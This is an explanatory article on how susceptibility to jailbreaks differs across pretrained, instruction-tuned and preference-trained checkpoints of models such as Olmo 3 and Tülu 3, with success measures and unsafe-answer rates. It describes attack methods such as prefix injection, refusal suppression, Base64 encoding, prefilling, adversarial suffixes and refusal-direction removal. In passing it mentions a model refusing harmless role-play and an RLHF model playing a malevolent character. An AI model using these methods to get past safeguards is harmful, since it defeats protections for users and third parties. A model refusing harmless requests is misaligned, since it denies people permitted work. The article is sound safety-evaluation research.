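# How susceptibility to jailbreaks changes from pretrained to instruction-tuned to preference-trained language models

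## Training stages, kinds of attack and two explanations of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks change the text of the request, by rewording it, placing it in a story or putting it into code. Others tamper with the model itself. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the textual kind as sending a modified prompt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt.

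Jailbreaks target chat models, which developers train in stages. They train a network to predict text, then train it on example answers to instructions, then on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The model learns some of its behaviour at each stage, and a jailbreak could exploit any of it. If an attack works before assistant training, its success can hardly depend on that training, but pretraining alone cannot explain an attack that starts to work only afterwards. Testing the same attack on the same model at different stages can therefore help show which training the attack depends on.

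### What each stage changes

Take a harmless request: explain, in exactly three paragraphs, how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, treats the stain request as text to continue. It contains knowledge about stains but has no settled habit of replying. It may produce an answer, but it may also produce a second question about grass stains or a complaint from another forum reader, because these also follow such questions on the web.

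The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is slightly less clear for recent base models. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Base on another 100 billion tokens, a step they call midtraining, and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. The model is still a next-token predictor, but it has seen many questions with tidy answers. An attack that relies on instructions might therefore work on it without giving us much evidence about what models learn from ordinary web text.

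Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models, used 939,344 prompts for SFT, with answers from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o. After SFT, the model treats the stain request as something to answer, even if none of the examples mentioned wine stains.

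Preference training works on comparisons. One answer to the stain request recommends cold water and salt; another recommends hot water, which can set the stain; a judge marks the first as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model r to many such judgements and then adjusts the chat model π to maximise

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π₀ the model as it stood when the stage began. The KL term measures how far the new model's outputs have drifted from the old one's, and β sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and maximises, over pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

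log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model scores well by making the preferred answer more likely than it used to be, relative to the rejected one. π₀ appears in both formulas, so both tie the new model to its former self.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule. For the stain request, a program counts the paragraphs and gives the reward only if there are three. Bad laundry advice in three paragraphs earns the same reward as good advice in three paragraphs.

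Not all developers follow this order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, ran reinforcement learning before DPO and then added a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

### Where the safety data enter

Safety data are training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or safe answers, or that rank such answers higher. Developers usually add them at SFT and again at preference training. In the Tülu 3 SFT mix, three safety and non-compliance collections supply 110,983 prompts, about 12% of the total. The same three collections make up about 5% of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational branch, and about 10% of its preference prompts. The collections also include harmless prompts, partly to stop the model from refusing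 innocent questions.

A model's safety after SFT depends a good deal on the training data. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety collections out of SFT for their 8B model (8 billion parameters), its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. Even that model had probably trained on some refusals, because answers collected from other chat assistants tend to contain them. For the general part of its training data, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) removed the rows from one safety collection and then also every reply that opened with a refusal. Without that second step, a model described as "tuned without safety data" has probably still trained on some refusals.

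A preference dataset can include harmful prompts without always marking the safe answer as preferred. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, though a judge using those criteria may still reward a sensible refusal. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. *How I Aligned Your Model* made a pair from a harmful prompt only if the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer to it, and always marked the refusal as preferred. Every such pair therefore trains refusal, whereas the other two methods train it only to the extent that the judge prefers refusals or the larger model gives them.

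The final reinforcement learning stage usually adds no safety data. Tülu 3 uses verifiable tasks in mathematics and precise instruction-following, and Olmo 3 adds code and general chat. Some models, such as those in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), receive safety interventions during pretraining, so even the base model has had some safety training.

### Kinds of attack

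The baseline for every comparison is a harmful request sent without disguise. Role-play asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Translation or encoding puts the request into another language or a form such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Examples in the prompt are invented exchanges, placed before the real request, in which an assistant complies with similar requests. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's answer, typically words of agreement, and lets the model continue. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that the attacker appends to the request. Removing the refusal direction leaves the prompt unchanged. It erases the average difference between the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests, which switches refusal off.

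These attacks require different kinds of access. Anyone with a chat window can try role-play or translation. Prefilling requires control over the model's side of the conversation, and removing the refusal direction requires the weights. Wei and colleagues considered only attackers who use a chat window and cannot see the weights or rewrite earlier messages, so their theory was not developed to explain the last two attacks.

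### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The first of the theory's two parts is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict, so that the model would do much worse at predicting text and following instructions if it refused.

The main example in *Jailbroken* is prefix injection, in which the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of consent and then deal with the harmful request. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful prompts under this attack, compared with 3% without it. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 complied with 6%. A second attack, refusal suppression, sets style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the prompts under these rules, and with none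 when the rules were inverted to invite apologies. The particular words therefore matter, but the gap between 22% and 6% is only five prompts, and prefix injection never worked on the other main model in the study, Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues doubt that scale will fix the problem, because they think it comes from the training objective. The version of RLHF used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, penalises drift from the earlier model, π₀, and includes a term for predicting pretraining text. They argue that safety training on this objective always trades safety off against older habits. That is a fair reading of the formula, but it does not show which older habits compete with safety. In the Tülu 3 recipe, π₀ is the SFT model, so the penalty preserves whatever SFT taught, including refusals, and preserves pretraining habits only if they survived SFT.

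The second part is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so the model has skills for which it never learned to refuse harmful requests. When a request uses one of these skills, the model answers competently but, in the paper's words, "without safety considerations". Base64 is the standard example, since GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. Unusual output formats and rare languages are other examples. On this account, a more capable model can be easier to attack, because the safety data must cover each new skill.

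### What each explanation predicts

Competing objectives combines two hypotheses, as the paper's account of prefix injection shows. The model writes the cheerful opening because its developers trained it, after pretraining, to follow harmless instructions. It then continues to the harmful part because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes in the text it learned from during pretraining. Both hypotheses also apply to refusal suppression. The model obeys the style rules, which makes the usual refusals less likely, and once it has started an answer, it tends to finish it.

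The two explanations are hard to tell apart using only a finished chat model. Comparing training stages helps separate them, because a base model has the habit of continuing text but little habit of following instructions. Prefilling also helps. The attacker writes the opening words of the response, so the model has no instruction to obey in producing them, and any success must come from how it continues.

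Gaps in safety data are a third explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an attack that relies on that cause alone. It uses two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the model's answer is judged harmful. The change in attack success rate (ΔASR) is the ASR with the attack minus the ASR for the same requests without it.

| Explanation | Pretrained model | Model tuned without safety data | Preference-trained model with safety data |
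|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation of text, learned in pretraining | The attack already steers the text towards harmful content | The attack still works, but ΔASR is small because plain requests mostly succeed | The attack brings back answers that refusals had replaced; ΔASR is large |
| Helpfulness, trained in afterwards | The attack has little effect | The model starts to obey the attack's instructions; ΔASR is again small because plain requests mostly succeed | The attack works, and further helpfulness training strengthens it unless safety training keeps pace |
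| Gaps in the safety data | A disguised request does no better than a plain one | A disguised request does no better than a plain one | The attack works on kinds of input that the safety data miss and fails on kinds they cover |

The first column distinguishes continuation from helpfulness as explanations. The middle column is harder to interpret because, under either explanation, an attack can add little to the ASR of a model that already answers nearly every plain request. The ASR in that column therefore has to be read alongside ΔASR. Real models of this type still refuse occasionally, which leaves some room to measure an attack's effect.

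The bottom right cell is a weaker test than it looks. If role-play attacks stop working after a developer adds them to the safety data, that fits a gap in the data, but it also fits a conflict of objectives that the added training settled in favor of refusal. Something like this may have happened with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which looks more like a blanket rule against role-play than an ability to recognize harmful requests.

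Real attacks can also exploit more than one cause. The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, so we shouldn't expect any single row to describe them.

### Why released checkpoints make the test possible

Wei and colleagues could not run this test because they had access only to the finished versions of GPT-4 and Claude, not to the base models or training data. They say their hypotheses got only "indirect confirmation" and ask for open replications.

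Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor way to isolate the effect of training. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) removed refusals from 24 models and found that the safety-training method was the strongest single predictor of how well the removal worked. But all the Qwen3 models in the sample shared one method, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the model family.

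The test needs a series of checkpoints, which are copies of one model's weights saved at successive points in its training. *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 from pretraining, along with the full text corpus. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released thousands of intermediate checkpoints and the data for SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Tülu 3 release lets a researcher give the same prompt to Llama 3.1 8B and to the SFT, DPO and final RLVR models trained in sequence from it. Olmo 3 offers three lines of training from one base model: Instruct, Think (which writes out its reasoning before it answers) and RL-Zero.

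Even so, two neighbouring checkpoints differ in training data as well as algorithm. The Olmo 3 lines also partly overlap, because Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares twelve of the 7B checkpoints, warns that differences in safety cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone, because the branches also differ in data and objectives.

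*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the data can matter. Changing the SFT safety data while keeping the same pretraining run altered which prompts broke the model more than changing the pretraining run while keeping the same safety data. This result comes from three base models, one pretraining recipe and one alternative set of safety data. Still, it is a good reason to check what developers put in the training data between two stages when an attack becomes more or less effective from one to the next.

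## What counts as a successful jailbreak of a pretrained model

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In principle, a base model never learned to refuse, so it has no refusals to overcome, and anyone comparing it with the chat models built on it must first decide what counts as success. Asked how to break into a locked house, a base model may give instructions, but it may also write three more questions about locks, repeat the request until it reaches its output limit, or start listing a hardware shop's opening hours. None of these outputs is a refusal, but only the instructions would help someone break in.

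### Four measures

The simplest measure is non-refusal. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of about 30 stock phrases such as "I cannot". This works tolerably well on chat models, because a chat model that doesn't refuse usually answers. A base model may instead continue the prompt with irrelevant text, such as a hardware shop's opening hours, and this measure would count that as a jailbreak. Phrase lists can also detect refusals where there are none. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) looks for the phrases anywhere in the response, so it counts a refusal when a base model continues a forum thread in which somebody writes "I'm sorry". The secondary judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also treats any reply under 50 characters as a refusal, which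 would include a base model's reply that stops after one short line. The paper acknowledges that this judge has defects and reports it only for comparison.

A second measure is whether the response contains harmful content. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) measures this with a language model judge, using the judge prompt from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The judge may mark a response unsafe only if the harmful content addresses the request, and it must mark an irrelevant response safe. Rambling therefore gets the same mark as a refusal, so a model too weak to answer looks cautious. Even on chat models, the first two measures can give different results. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports both, and gives examples of responses that contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, and of a response that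 opens with a refusal but then supplies the harmful text.

Stricter criteria count a jailbreak as successful only if the harmful content is useful. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) requires malicious content that "meaningfully advances harmful behavior", so a promise to help is not enough. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4 to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counts only scores of 4 and above as truly harmful. Base models tend to score low on these criteria because they write poorly. Those low scores are appropriate for assessing misuse risk, but they don't show whether the model has any resistance to harmful requests.

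The fourth measure is ΔASR, the ASR with the attack minus the ASR without it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports it because ASR alone cannot show whether an attack is effective. In the paper's tests without an attack, Koala-7B, a chat model fine-tuned on other chat models' answers, gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests from one benchmark, and Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. An ASR of 40% under attack would therefore be a gain of 8 points for Koala-7B and 40 for Llama2-7B-Chat.

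Meade and colleagues also set negative values of ΔASR to zero. This matters little for a chat model whose attack success rate starts near zero, but a base model can easily have a real negative ΔASR, since a string of odd tokens may turn a passable answer into gibberish. Setting those values to zero hides the drops and biases the average of several noisy results upwards.

Papers use the term "attack success rate" for different measures. *Safety Offset Learning* uses it for the non-refusal rate, and Meade and colleagues use it for a measure based on judgements of harm. In the table below, ΔASR is based on harmful content.

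| Output of the base model | Non-refusal | Harmful content | Useful harmful content | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambles off the subject | Success | Failure, the same mark as a refusal | Failure | Zero, though the attack may have changed how often the model rambles |
| Repeats the request | Success | Failure under a strict judge; a loose one may react to the words of the request | Failure | A false gain if the attack gives a loose judge more harmful words to react to |
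| Writes more harmful questions | Success | Failure if the judge insists on an answer, otherwise uncertain | Failure | A false gain if the attack prompts more such questions and the judge is loose |

One fix is to drop broken outputs with a coherence filter before computing the rate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* uses fixed rules, adapted from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, to remove outputs that are repetitive or echo the prompt, then calculates the non-refusal rate on the remaining outputs. The main judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* instead labels confused responses separately and keeps them in the total. This choice affects the measured rate.

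### The same outputs under each measure

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a base model, the SFT model trained from it, and the DPO model trained from the SFT model, first plainly and then with an attack. She sorts every output by hand. She labels a coherent reply "harmless" if it contains neither a refusal nor harmful content. For example, a reply with advice on choosing a better lock is harmless.

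| Model and condition (invented) | Refused | Incoherent | Harmless | Harmful | Useful, among the harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | 35 | 40 | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Base, attack | 20 | 50 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| SFT, plain | 60 | 1 | 9 | 30 | 20 |
| SFT, attack | 30 | 2 | 10 | 58 | 38 |
| DPO, plain | 92 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DPO, attack | 45 | 0 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

Each measure now gives a figure for every model under attack.

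| Measure (invented data) | Base | SFT | DPO | Most to least vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | 80% | 70% | 55% | Base, SFT, DPO |
| Non-refusal among coherent outputs | 60% | 69% | 55% | SFT, base, DPO |
| Harmful content (ASR) | 18% | 58% | 46% | SFT, DPO, base |
| Useful harmful content | 5% | 38% | 42% | DPO, SFT, base |
| ΔASR, in points | 2 | 28 | 42 | DPO, SFT, base |

The base model is the most vulnerable of the three models in the first row and the least vulnerable in the last three rows. The SFT and DPO models also switch order, because the DPO model refuses more often but writes better answers when it complies, and it started from a much lower ASR.

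In a sample of 100 outputs, the attack reduced the base model's refusals by 15 and increased incoherent outputs by 10. Harmful outputs rose by only 2, which could easily be chance, so counting only refusals would exaggerate the attack's effect. The coherence filter only partly solves this problem. The harmful share of coherent outputs rises from 16 of 60 (27%) to 18 of 50 (36%), but most of that increase comes from the filter removing the ten additional outputs that the attack made incoherent.

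The choice of success measure affects what we can conclude about why a jailbreak works. If an attack exploits a model's tendency to continue text, it should already steer a base model towards harmful content. Counting every non-refusal as a success makes almost any attack appear to work on a base model, which is poor evidence for this explanation. If success requires usefully harmful output, every attack may appear to fail, but that would be equally poor evidence against it. ASR and ΔASR on harmful content come closest to testing the explanation, provided the underlying counts are available.

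### Base models that refuse

The 35 refusals in the invented example are plausible. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built on each. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. The base models' true refusal rate might be higher, because their wording varies more and the researchers expected the phrase list to miss some of their refusals.

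They then looked for the mechanism by computing a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat model. Adding either direction to the base models' activations made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated refusals. For those two families, this is good evidence that the base model already contains a mechanism for refusing and that chat training strengthens it.

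The results were weaker for LLaMA 1. It refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more often, though many of these induced refusals were what the researchers called incompetent, meaning that the model claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. Removing a direction didn't stop the base model from refusing, and in Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, removal worked only with the direction taken from Vicuna itself. Chat training may have changed the refusal mechanism more in this family, but the weaker results could also be due to LLaMA 1 being a less capable model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

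The researchers also tested Pythia 12B, an older open model. With only bare labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt added, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. That prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention refusing. The researchers had left it out of the LLaMA 1 test so that the base model couldn't pick up its behaviour from the prompt. Because such a short prompt changed Pythia's refusal rate so much, the rate reflects both the model and the prompt, and the researchers warned against reading much into the exact figures.

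Readers of the experiment disputed whether these were true base models. Outsiders didn't know what Qwen 1.5 was pretrained on, but the technical report for its successor, Qwen2, lists instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models among the pretraining material. The Gemma 2 report describes filtering out unsafe text. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release also contains its refusals, which a base model could learn to imitate. LLaMA 1 is the main evidence against this as a full explanation of the refusals, because its developers gathered its web text before ChatGPT came out. One critic withdrew an objection after considering that case. Another suggestion is that the models learned to refuse from people online, who often say they can't help because they don't know how.

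Ordinary web text seems able to teach a model to refuse in some fashion. Chatbot text or filtering may still have contributed to the more polished refusals and to the mechanism that Qwen and Gemma share with their chat versions. The researchers tried steering on only one model with pre-ChatGPT web data, and that model's refusals were the least like those of its chat model.

Newer base models vary even more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests, without any attack, to three base models and their tuned versions. Ministral-3-8B refused 29.5% as a base model and 85.5% after instruction tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 47.5% to 96%. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B already refused 97.5%, so tuning could add little. The paper suggests that developers now filter pretraining data or add safety examples to it, as some researchers openly do. *Safety Pretraining*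 (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker declines and explains why, with the speakers' names and occupations varied. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested its pretrained models before any SFT and found an ASR of 9.89% for the baseline, against 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions with safety reflections in their pretraining data. Even the baseline's rate is low, but a low rate can result from poor answers as easily as from caution.

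A higher refusal rate in a base model may not mean fewer harmful answers. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal and compliance separately on three models with pretraining only. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. On another set, their attack success rates were 48%, 33% and 42%, respectively. Llama therefore had both the highest refusal rate and the highest attack success rate, although the use of different requests limits the comparison.

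Yu and colleagues then searched each network for a small group of neurons, with less than 1% of the parameters, that could produce refusals by itself. Switching off that group nearly eliminated refusals and raised the ASR to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it far less. This suggests that many of the refusals had been preventing harmful answers. However, the search also rewarded groups whose removal left the network compliant, so some of the increase may reflect how the researchers chose the neurons.

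### Templates, samples and where the answer ends

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Models learn the template mainly in SFT, so giving every checkpoint identical text is not a fully neutral comparison. In the 2024 experiment, Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's chat template, so the researchers altered the template slightly, replacing "model" with "assistant" and adding colons. Qwen's base model had no trouble with its template, which may mean its pretraining data included chat-like text.

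Giving the base model its own prompt format avoids the incoherence, but then the format changes along with the training stage. It is more informative to test every checkpoint with both the plain format and the chat template. Even plain labels carry meaning. One reader of the 2024 experiment remarked that a base model would probably give a "henchman" fewer scruples than an "assistant". Putting examples of compliance in the prompt, or starting the response with a refusal, would influence a base model's output even more.

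Measured success rates also depend on how responses are sampled. The 2024 experiment used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one output per request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also drew one response per prompt when comparing checkpoints. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* drew 20 per prompt at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's own probabilities. It cites a finding by Larsen that random sampling changes a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. One response per request can give a usable average over many requests, but it doesn't reliably show which requests break a model. Studies that count a success if any of several responses is harmful will report higher rates than studies that average across responses.

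Researchers also have to decide where a base model's answer ends. A chat model learns to stop when it has finished, but a base model may go on to write the user's next question and answer that too. Unless the researcher cuts the text at the next speaker label, the judge may mark an answer to a question that the model made up. This is more likely when the length limit is higher. Meade and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens, enough for a chat model to refuse or begin complying, while *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* allowed 512.

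A model can also reach its output limit before it gives an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports the share of responses with a recorded answer and doesn't count a missing answer as a refusal. This precaution was meant for models that write out their reasoning first, but it is just as necessary when evaluating base models.

### How wrong the judge can be

A crude judge can be good enough for comparing models, because an error that affects both models about equally mostly drops out of the difference. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared tuned models whose pretraining had ended on different text, and scored the same outputs with a phrase list and with a trained refusal classifier. On one benchmark, the gap between the models was 13.2 points with the phrase list and 12.2 with the classifier. On another, it was 11.3 and 9.8.

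A judge's errors can bias the measured rate of successful jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used WildGuard, a classifier that labels each response as a refusal or not, and reported a mean non-refusal rate of 0.528 on jailbreak prompts across 150 tuned models. Two authors then labelled 400 responses by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels or knowing which model had written each response. Among the responses used to check the rates, they labelled 29.7% as non-refusals, while WildGuard had labelled 54.9% that way. WildGuard caught almost all real compliance (a recall of 0.977), but only about half of the responses it flagged as compliant were (a precision of 0.528, which matches the mean rate by coincidence). Multiplying the rate by WildGuard's precision, separately for each source of prompts, lowered the mean to 0.278, with a 95% interval from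 0.230 to 0.324.

The human labels are also open to dispute. After an earlier audit, the labelling guide was changed to count a response as a refusal if it keeps the story or role in the request but leaves out the requested content. The two labellers disagreed 28 times over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, and the same person chose "refusal" in 27 of those cases. Some of the correction therefore depends on how a refusal is defined. Still, a judge that nearly doubles the rate is a serious problem for any study that treats the judge's numbers as absolute.

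Judge error is also a problem for ΔASR, because the errors may not cancel. In the earlier audit, WildGuard's labels matched the human labels on about 84% of responses for the two sources of jailbreak prompts, and on 90.5% to 93.6% for the other five sources. On the jailbreak prompts, most of its errors were refusals misclassified as compliance. If a judge makes this mistake more often under attack, some of the apparent effect of the attack is judge error.

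Precision may also differ between training stages. In the earlier audit, it was 0.64, 0.53 and 0.75 for the released SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 1B. Each estimate rests on a small share of 1,200 responses from 15 models, and the researchers did not claim that accuracy differs between models. But comparing stages assumes that accuracy is the same across models, which nobody has shown. All the models in these audits had been through at least SFT, so the audits don't show how accurate WildGuard would be on a base model's output.

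### What a fair comparison has to report

A report of a jailbreak should first give the full name of the checkpoint tested. Many papers on fine-tuning use "base" for whatever model they started from. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* calls one of its models the "base instruction-tuned model", but also uses "Base" for Olmo 3 before any assistant training. Readers who confuse the two could think a model learned to refuse in pretraining when it learned to in SFT. Yu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "pretrained-only". The report should also state whether the pretraining data contained instructions, chatbot transcripts or safety examples, if the developer has disclosed this.

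Studies should report the number of refused, incoherent, harmless and harmful outputs for each checkpoint, on the same requests with and without the attack. Readers can calculate non-refusal, ASR and ΔASR from these counts, with or without a coherence filter, but they can't recover the counts from an ASR. Studies should report negative values of ΔASR as they are. If they also score usefulness, they should put it in a separate column so that readers don't mistake poor writing for caution.

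The method section should give the full text placed around each request, including any system prompt, along with the number of samples, the temperature, the length limit and the rule for ending an answer. Human labels should cover both conditions at every stage, including the base model, since the judge's errors may differ between stages and conditions.

Testing the model on harmless requests in the same format would also help. If a base model can't explain how to remove a wine stain from a shirt under a given template, its failure to explain how to commit a burglary under that template is not evidence of safety.

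## Unsafe answers at each released stage of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of pretrained and preference-trained models. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers to chat with an Anthropic model and try to get it to say harmful things, a practice called red-teaming. They tested four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and assigned workers to models at random without telling them which they had. The plain model was a pretrained model given one example conversation before the chat. The prompted model was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With rejection sampling, the prompted model generated 16 answers, and the worker saw only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The RLHF model was the prompted model trained to maximise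 the same preference model's score.

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference to the other three types. Workers found the plain and prompted models about equally easy to attack. Rejection sampling gave the most resistant models overall, which the researchers thought was partly because those models were evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model was about as resistant as the rejection sampling model.

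The RLHF trend is weaker evidence than it sounds because it appears in the preference model's scores, which RLHF had trained the model to maximise, and not in the workers' ratings of their own success. Those ratings are not fully reliable either. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker on whether an attack had worked was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

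Ganguli and colleagues also found in informal tests that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character on request and write offensive text in that role. They attributed this to its helpfulness, but reported no test of the same role-play on the plain model. Outsiders couldn't run one because Anthropic released the 38,961 attack conversations but not the models. Replaying a conversation on another model would be a poor substitute, since each worker had adapted to one model's replies. The study also had no ordinary SFT model between the prompted and RLHF versions, so it can't show which stage of a modern training recipe makes a model refuse.

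### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests twelve released 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 on the same harmful requests: the base model, the SFT, DPO and final RL versions of both Instruct and Think, and five RL-Zero models. The test uses 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers twelve kinds of hazard, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories of request. None of the requests was disguised, so a higher rate of unsafe answers after a training stage doesn't necessarily mean the model became easier to jailbreak.

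Each model answered each request once, using greedy decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked a final answer unsafe if the answer gave substantive help with the harmful request, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers marked unsafe. For the SORRY-Bench requests, the researchers also used that benchmark's own judge, a version of Mistral 7B that decides whether an answer fulfils the request.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
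|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
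| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

SFT brings by far the largest change. Ettinger and colleagues built OLMo 3 Instruct on the Think SFT checkpoint, so most of the fall in unsafe answers came before the model saw any Instruct data. Its rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% with Think SFT, then to 3.0% after training on the Instruct data.

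The base model's 39.0% is the least reliable number in the sequence. The base model received its requests in a plain completion format, while the later models received them in a chat template. An unknown number of the other 61% of its answers were also off topic. If many were, the fall at SFT among answers that made sense was larger than the table suggests.

DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and under both judges. The increases were small on SORRY-Bench, where the Instruct model went from about 13 unsafe answers to 23. On AILuminate, the same model went from about 58 to 107 unsafe answers out of 1,200.

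Two runs of the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same greedy settings give a sense of how much of this could be noise. They scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. The final Instruct model's 3.9% on SORRY-Bench matches one of the SFT runs, so the two models are indistinguishable by that measure. The rise to 9.8% on AILuminate is much too big to explain this way, and fulfilment as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge also rose from 14.2% to 24.1%. The Instruct model probably became somewhat more willing to answer plain harmful requests after SFT, with most of the change coming from DPO.

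The effect of the final reinforcement learning stage is less consistent. In the Instruct branch, the unsafe rate fell by 1.4 points on one benchmark and rose by 0.9 on the other, and both changes could easily be chance. In the Think branch, it fell on both benchmarks, by 4.6 and 2.9 points. These drops cancelled all of the rise from DPO on SORRY-Bench and about two thirds of it on AILuminate.

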